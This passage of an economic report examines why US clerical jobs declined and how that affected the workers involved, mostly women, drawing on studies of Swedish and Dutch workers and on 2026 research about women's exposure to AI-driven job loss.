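Clerical employment can grow because the whole economy grows, because industries with many clerks grow fastest, or because clerks become a larger share of the workers within industries. The economy added about four million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982. Overall economic growth accounted for three million of them, and faster growth in industries with many clerks accounted for 600,000. The rising share of clerks within industries added at most 450,000. Only a few industries, notably finance, showed signs that machines were replacing clerks, and growth in finance outweighed that effect by more than six to one.

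They also objected that Leontief and Duchin, like Roessner, had assumed that office work would change radically while customers kept wanting the same things. If automation made services cheaper, people would buy more of them, and firms might invent new ones. Producing goods and services had also required more and more information for decades.

Here is how the main forecasts turned out:

| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
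|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Average growth, 1982–95 | Clerical jobs grew 9% from 1980 to 1997; all jobs grew 33% |
| Hunt and Hunt | No significant decline; growth not much below average for a decade | No decline in the 1990s, but growth far below average |
| Leontief and Duchin | Almost 18% of jobs in 1978, about 11% in 2000 | 17% in 1980, 14% in 1998, below 12% by 2019 |

The optimists were right about the number of jobs in the short run. Anyone who trained as a clerk in 1986 on their advice would have found plenty of vacancies ten years later, though not as a typist. But both were wrong about growth. The Bureau correctly predicted that staffing ratios would start to fall, but underestimated how far they would fall.

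About half of the fall in clerical work that Leontief and Duchin expected by 2000 had happened by then, and most of it had happened by 2019. The comparison is approximate because their definition of clerical work included cashiers. They were roughly right about the size of the change but about twenty years early. Part of their reasoning was also wrong, because they expected typing to become enormously faster, and instead it passed to other people.

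Hunt and Hunt's objection was right about demand, since Americans wanted far more information and firms invented new services. But they wrongly assumed that clerks would supply them. Computers handled most of the extra work, as Autor, Levy and Murnane's model would later imply.

### Computers against other causes

Several other things could explain why there are eight or nine million fewer clerks than the 1980 share would imply. Offshoring's effect is the easiest to put an upper limit on. India and the Philippines have comparable offshoring industries, which together employ perhaps three to four million people. Even if each of these workers had replaced one American clerk, they would account for less than half of the gap. The true share is probably much smaller, because many of them serve other countries, do work that isn't clerical, or do work that American firms would never have paid for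 at home.

Outsourcing within the United States explains even less. If a hospital closes its billing office and pays a contractor to do the work, the billing jobs move from health care to business services, but they are still billing jobs. The national number of clerks falls only if the contractor needs fewer of them. Outsourcing can make an industry appear to have automated when it has only hired contractors, and it can lower pay, as it may have for medical transcriptionists.

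Renamed jobs are harder to measure. They affect the total only if the new title, such as office manager, isn't clerical. In 2025 the United States had 31 million people in management, business and financial occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If one in ten of them did what a clerk did in 1980, that would explain about three million of the missing jobs. Nobody has shown that the proportion is that high, but something close to it is possible, and would make renaming a more important cause than offshoring. Renaming can't explain the disappearance of typists or keyers, since few people with other titles spend all day copying text or figures for somebody else.

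Women's better opportunities may also have reduced the supply of clerks, since many women who would once have become secretaries became managers, accountants or lawyers. But if a shortage of applicants had been the main cause of the decline, employers would have had to raise clerks' pay faster than other women's. In Autor and Thompson's figures, clerical pay rose much more slowly than women's average pay between 1980 and 2018, which suggests that falling demand for clerks mattered more.

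That leaves computers as the main cause, if we include the clerical work they enabled other people to do. The largest losses were in typing, secretarial work, data entry and bookkeeping, where software either did the task or made it easy enough for a manager or customer to do. Computers also made much of the offshoring possible. Recessions affected when firms cut clerical jobs, but clerks' share of employment also fell while the economy was growing.

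## What happened to the workers

As her occupation collapsed, a typist could do well, perhaps by becoming an office manager, or she could lose her job at 55 and never find another. Job counts don't distinguish between these outcomes. Several good studies do, by following individuals for years, though most of the people in them weren't female office workers.

### Shrinking without layoffs

The size of an occupation depends on how many people enter it as well as how many leave. Suppose 15% of secretaries leave every year to retire, raise children or take another job, and employers hire just enough people to replace them. If employers then start leaving one vacancy in six unfilled, the occupation shrinks by 2.5% a year. After 20 years it is 40% smaller, although nobody has lost her job. The number of secretaries and administrative assistants did fall by 40% between 2004 and 2024. (The 15% is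 invented, but it is only half the rate at which Cabot Bank's exceptions clerks used to leave.)

An occupation that shrinks through attrition grows older, because fewer young people join it. Savage reports that 34% of secretaries and administrative assistants, about 700,000 people, are 55 or older, compared with 23% of all workers. If most of them retire in the next ten years, the occupation could shrink faster than it has shrunk since 2004, even without layoffs.

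Nobody appears to have worked out how much of the clerical decline came through attrition and how much through layoffs. Employers used both, as Cabot's reorganisation and the law firms' layoffs showed.

The closest evidence covers all routine jobs, not just clerical ones. In *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) used US survey data that link the same person's answers at different dates, and found that routine jobs declined because fewer people were entering them, not because more people were leaving. According to the underlying paper, *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2014), most of the change came from the behaviour of the young, and changes in the make-up of the population explained relatively little.

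This suggests that attrition mattered more than a wave of layoffs, but clerks who were laid off may still have struggled to find similar work. Employers have always laid off some clerks. A secretary who lost her job in 1975 could expect to find another one, and she would then have counted as entering a routine job. If a secretary laid off in 2010 couldn't find another such job, the number entering fell, even though the number leaving was no higher than before. Low entry can therefore reflect older women who couldn't get back in as well as young women who never applied.

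### Swedish workers in shrinking occupations

The best evidence on how a shrinking occupation affects the people in it comes from Sweden. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) used official records to follow 877,000 people who were working in 1985, when they were aged 25 to 36, and added up what each earned from 1986 to 2013. It counted an occupation as declining if its American equivalent lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 1984 and 2016. It then compared people in declining occupations with people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 pay in other occupations.

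Edin and colleagues found that people in declining occupations earned about 5% less over 28 years, or roughly 17 months' pay. When they compared only people in similar occupations and industries, the loss was about 2%, or seven months' pay. Losses were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. People in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost between 8% and 11%.

Many people avoided larger losses by changing occupation. In general,

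average loss = loss if you stay − share who switch × (loss if you stay − loss if you switch).

In the Swedish data, the lowest-paid workers had the largest earnings losses, probably because switching occupations is hardest for them and they take longer to find another job. The lowest-paid third spent more time unemployed and in retraining. Edin and colleagues use the example of typists who can become cashiers to show why the best-paid might be expected to lose most. If typists could switch without difficulty or delay, the best typists would lose most because few of them would be equally good cashiers, while the worst typists would have little to lose.

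These averages mainly describe men in factories. Only about a quarter of the people in declining occupations were women, and about 60% worked in manufacturing. Edin and colleagues counted typists and office telephone operators as declining, but not secretaries, because the American handbooks they used show secretarial jobs growing, though household surveys show them falling. Many secretaries were therefore in the comparison group. If they also lost out, the study underestimates how much women in offices lost.

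Edin and colleagues do give separate results for women and men. The table converts the earnings losses to percentages of each sex's average.

| Loss for people in declining occupations | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Years of employment, compared with similar people | 1.0 | 0.2* |
| Years of employment, also comparing similar occupations and industries | 0.2* | none |
| Earnings, compared with similar people | 1%* | 3% |
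| Earnings, also comparing similar occupations and industries | under 1%* | 1% |

*Could be chance.

On the broader comparison, women lost about a year of work over 24 years, but the effect on their earnings is unclear. Another version of the calculation, which accounts for each woman's pay rank within her occupation, gives an earnings loss of 5% for a woman in the middle of that ranking. The narrower comparison again shows almost no loss. We can safely say only that these women spent somewhat longer out of work and that their average loss of earnings was probably modest.

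Swedish workers also had advantages that American clerks lacked, including strong unions and generous public spending on retraining. The National Research Council noted in 1987 that workers in many European countries had more say than Americans in how employers introduced new technology. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in an earlier analysis of American data, though those estimates were less precise, so Swedish institutions can't fully explain why the losses were modest.

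### People who stayed and firms that automated

*The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* reviews the economist Guido Matias Cortes's research on American men in routine jobs, which used a survey that interviews the same families year after year. Men who stayed in routine jobs had much slower long-run pay growth than men who left, even those who left for less skilled manual work. The men who left may have been more ambitious or had better offers, so a man who stayed wouldn't necessarily have gained as much by leaving.

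These results cover only men and may not apply to clerical women. The average pay of bookkeeping clerks, most of them women, rose as their numbers fell. Cortes and his colleagues found in their 2014 research that workers in routine office jobs, who tended to be educated women, were often moving up to better occupations.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2025), which James Bessen, who also studied bank tellers, wrote with other economists, looks at Dutch firms instead of occupations. Dutch records show how much each firm spent on automation, and many firms spent heavily in one year and little in others. Bessen and his colleagues could therefore compare workers before and after a burst of spending with workers at firms that automated later. The July 2020 draft covers 2000 to 2016.

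Workers at a firm that automated became more likely to leave it. Over five years they lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings, or a little under five weeks' pay, because they worked fewer days. Older workers, moderately educated workers and workers at small firms lost more. Many clerks are older and moderately educated.

But Bessen and his colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers, the kind of technology that changed clerical work. Firms may have cut office jobs through attrition. The result may also reflect the period, since by 2000 most offices had computers and much of the spending probably replaced old machines. The study also left out banks, insurers and public employers, all of which employ many clerks.

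These studies make it unlikely that the average clerk suffered a financial disaster. They are much weaker evidence about the women who did worst, such as a low-paid typist who lost her job in a recession at 55, because an average loss of a few percent can include large losses for a small number of people.

### The next generation

If employed women had been as likely to do clerical work in 2025 as in 1980, about 25 million would have been clerks instead of 11.6 million. Many of the roughly 13 million who work elsewhere were born after 1980, so they never lost a clerical job. They chose among the jobs available when they left school or college.

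Women with degrees benefited from the change. *The "End of Men" and Rise of Women* finds that since 1980 they have become more likely to hold well-paid professional and managerial jobs, while men with degrees have become less likely to. This happened even though the number of female graduates grew much faster than the number of male graduates.

Computers seem to have contributed to women's move into occupations that need social and analytical skills. In *Automation and Gender*, Patricia Cortés, Feng and colleagues compared American local labour markets that were more and less exposed to automation. In the more exposed markets, women moved into these occupations more than men did, and men and women became more likely to work in the same occupations. College attainment also rose more in these markets among young workers, especially women.

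Cortés and colleagues suggest this happened partly because women have an advantage in social skills, which became more valuable as machines took over routine tasks. A simpler explanation is that a young woman who could no longer count on an office job after high school had more reason to get a degree. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that computers were the main reason women's careers changed. Claudia Goldin, in the National Research Council's 1987 collection, considered women's rising education the most important factor in their changing position at work, and that rise began long before the personal computer.

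Women without degrees had a harder time. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that men with little education and women with a mid-level education accounted for most of the fall in routine employment. These groups also accounted for much of the rise in the number of people without jobs and much of the growth in low-paid manual and service work, such as caring, cleaning and serving food.

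This finding and the earlier one, that women in routine office jobs moved up, can both be true because they cover different people. The earlier finding is based on people who already had an office job, and often some education and experience. The later one is based on comparing groups over time, so it includes younger women who would once have gone into an office after high school but never got the chance. The decline in office jobs may have hurt these younger women more than it hurt existing clerks.

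Care work absorbed many workers without degrees. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States had more than four million home health and personal care aides in 2024, most of them women. Their median pay was about $35,000, roughly a quarter less than a secretary's. The evidence on retail is weaker because economists who study routine jobs usually put sales and office work in the same category, so a woman who works as a cashier instead of a filing clerk still counts as a routine worker in their figures.

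Automation also explains less of this than the timing might suggest. In Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu's model of the economy, better automation alone produced a relatively small part of the shift from routine work to low-paid service work and unemployment, so other changes must have mattered too.

### Computers and the gap between men's and women's pay

Women's pay rose relative to men's while these jobs were disappearing. American women working full-time earned about 64% as much as men in 1980 and about 83% in the mid-2020s, based on median weekly earnings from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

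Computers may have helped narrow the pay gap between American women and men by removing more routine tasks from women's jobs than from men's. The economists Sandra Black and Alexandra Spitz-Oener found a similar pattern in West Germany. They attributed a substantial part of the narrowing there to changes in the work women and men did, above all the decline of routine tasks in women's jobs.

This is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the effects of women's rising education and their longer, less interrupted careers. The American gap narrowed by 19 percentage points, about eight of them in the 1980s, when clerical employment was still growing. The disappearance of clerical jobs can't explain the narrowing in that decade, though computers were already changing the work and may have contributed. The gap can also narrow for unwelcome reasons. Average pay among employed women rises if low-paid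 women stop working, and men's lead shrinks if factory workers' pay stagnates.

Not all women gained equally. In office support, women with degrees pulled further ahead of those without as firms adopted new software. The average gap between women and men can therefore shrink while the gap among women grows.

### Race and region

Black women had less time than white women to benefit from clerical work. Most offices hired few of them before the 1960s, and in 1980 they were still less likely than white women to be clerks. Those who were clerks were more likely to work in data entry, which later lost most of its jobs. This put more of them at risk of losing their jobs, but it doesn't show what happened to those who left.

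Recent evidence on race has the same weakness. *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* (Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins, 2026) examines the occupations that AI is most likely to affect. According to a news summary, Sharma's *AI poses greater job threat to women than men, shows study* (2026), women hold 83% of the jobs in the 15 most vulnerable occupations. White women, Latinas, and American Indian and Alaska Native women have the highest exposure. A group can have low exposure because its members have secure jobs that AI can't do, or because employers kept them out of office work.

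Where a clerk lives affects how easily she can find another job. A secretary who loses her job in a big city can apply to hundreds of employers, but in a small state capital the government may employ most of the clerks, and those it lays off have few similar employers to try. Places that lost more routine jobs between 1990 and 2016 also had larger falls in the share of adults in the workforce. Most of the people who dropped out, women as well as men, did not have degrees.

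### Six million workers and AI

In January 2026 the Brookings Institution published *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues), which estimated how many American workers would struggle if AI took their jobs. It ranked 356 occupations by how much of the work AI language models could help with, and then by how easily workers could change jobs. The second ranking combined workers' savings, their age, how well their skills suited other growing occupations, and whether they lived in densely populated areas.

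About 37.1 million people worked in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt, such as software developers and lawyers. Another 6.1 million were in occupations in the bottom quarter for ability to adapt, and 86% of them were women. Mark Muro, one of the Brookings researchers, told CBS News that this reflected the jobs women do, not their competence. Office clerks were the largest group, at 2.5 million, followed by secretaries and administrative assistants, receptionists, and medical secretaries.

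Age and location are both reasons for concern. Manning and colleagues cite research on the recession that began in 2007, in which people aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44. The vulnerable occupations make up 2.4% to 6.9% of jobs, depending on the metropolitan area, and their share is highest in small ones, including college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky.

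The estimate depends heavily on the method. The working paper *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) also gives 6.1 million, but the version published as a book chapter gives 3.3 million. Both versions score whole occupations, so a 30-year-old secretary in Chicago and a 60-year-old one in Laramie count as equally adaptable. The research behind the scores also mostly covers isolated job losses. If AI reduced the need for receptionists, secretaries and office clerks at once, none of them could easily move into the others' jobs, and adapting would be harder than the scores imply.

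In October 2026 the Pew Research Center compared actual employment in 2017 to 2019 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*). Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much generative AI could do or assist with their important tasks. Bank tellers scored 1.64 and accountants 3.09, according to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

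This table gives the change in employment associated with each additional point of exposure:

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8%* | +0.7%* |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

*Could be chance.

Women's employment held steady overall, although it fell among women without degrees. The most likely reason is that the number of women with degrees in the exposed occupations grew enough to offset that fall. That would continue the shift towards graduates in office jobs, which began well before ChatGPT.

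The men's large percentage gains amount to few jobs because they start from a small base. *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026) points out that relatively few men without degrees work in highly exposed jobs, and many more drive lorries, move freight or work in construction. Women without degrees are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists or customer service representatives, so losses in exposed jobs affect a larger share of them.

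Pew's comparison doesn't show that AI caused any of these changes, because it starts several years before ChatGPT and spans the pandemic. Secretaries' jobs were already disappearing, and many women who left them had reached retirement age. If the same comparison between two periods before 2020 showed that women without degrees were already losing ground in the same occupations, AI would be a less likely explanation.

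Payroll records show a different pattern for young workers. Fortune (2026) describes an analysis of 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Young women's employment grew more slowly than young men's, but the difference was about the same in jobs AI barely affects as in jobs it could largely do. If AI were causing the gap, the gap should be wider in the more exposed jobs. The payroll analysis and Pew's study cover different people and periods, so both could be right, but the payroll data are a good reason not to attribute Pew's result to AI yet.

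Neither Brookings nor Pew followed individual women. Brookings estimated which workers would have trouble after losing a job, but not how many will lose one. Pew's job counts can't show whether the women no longer in an occupation retired, found better work or are unemployed. Finding out will take several more years of records like Sweden's.

The Swedish results may also be too reassuring about AI. Edin and colleagues studied occupations that declined over decades, which gave people time to retire or move, and they warn that faster change could hurt workers more. Employers can cut jobs quickly without layoffs by hiring fewer beginners, and studies of people who lost office jobs leave out women who never got a first one. Seo and Chung's *When AI Met Gender* cites an August 2026 survey in which 36% of British firms said they had cut entry-level jobs, with most of the larger firms blaming AI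 and automation.
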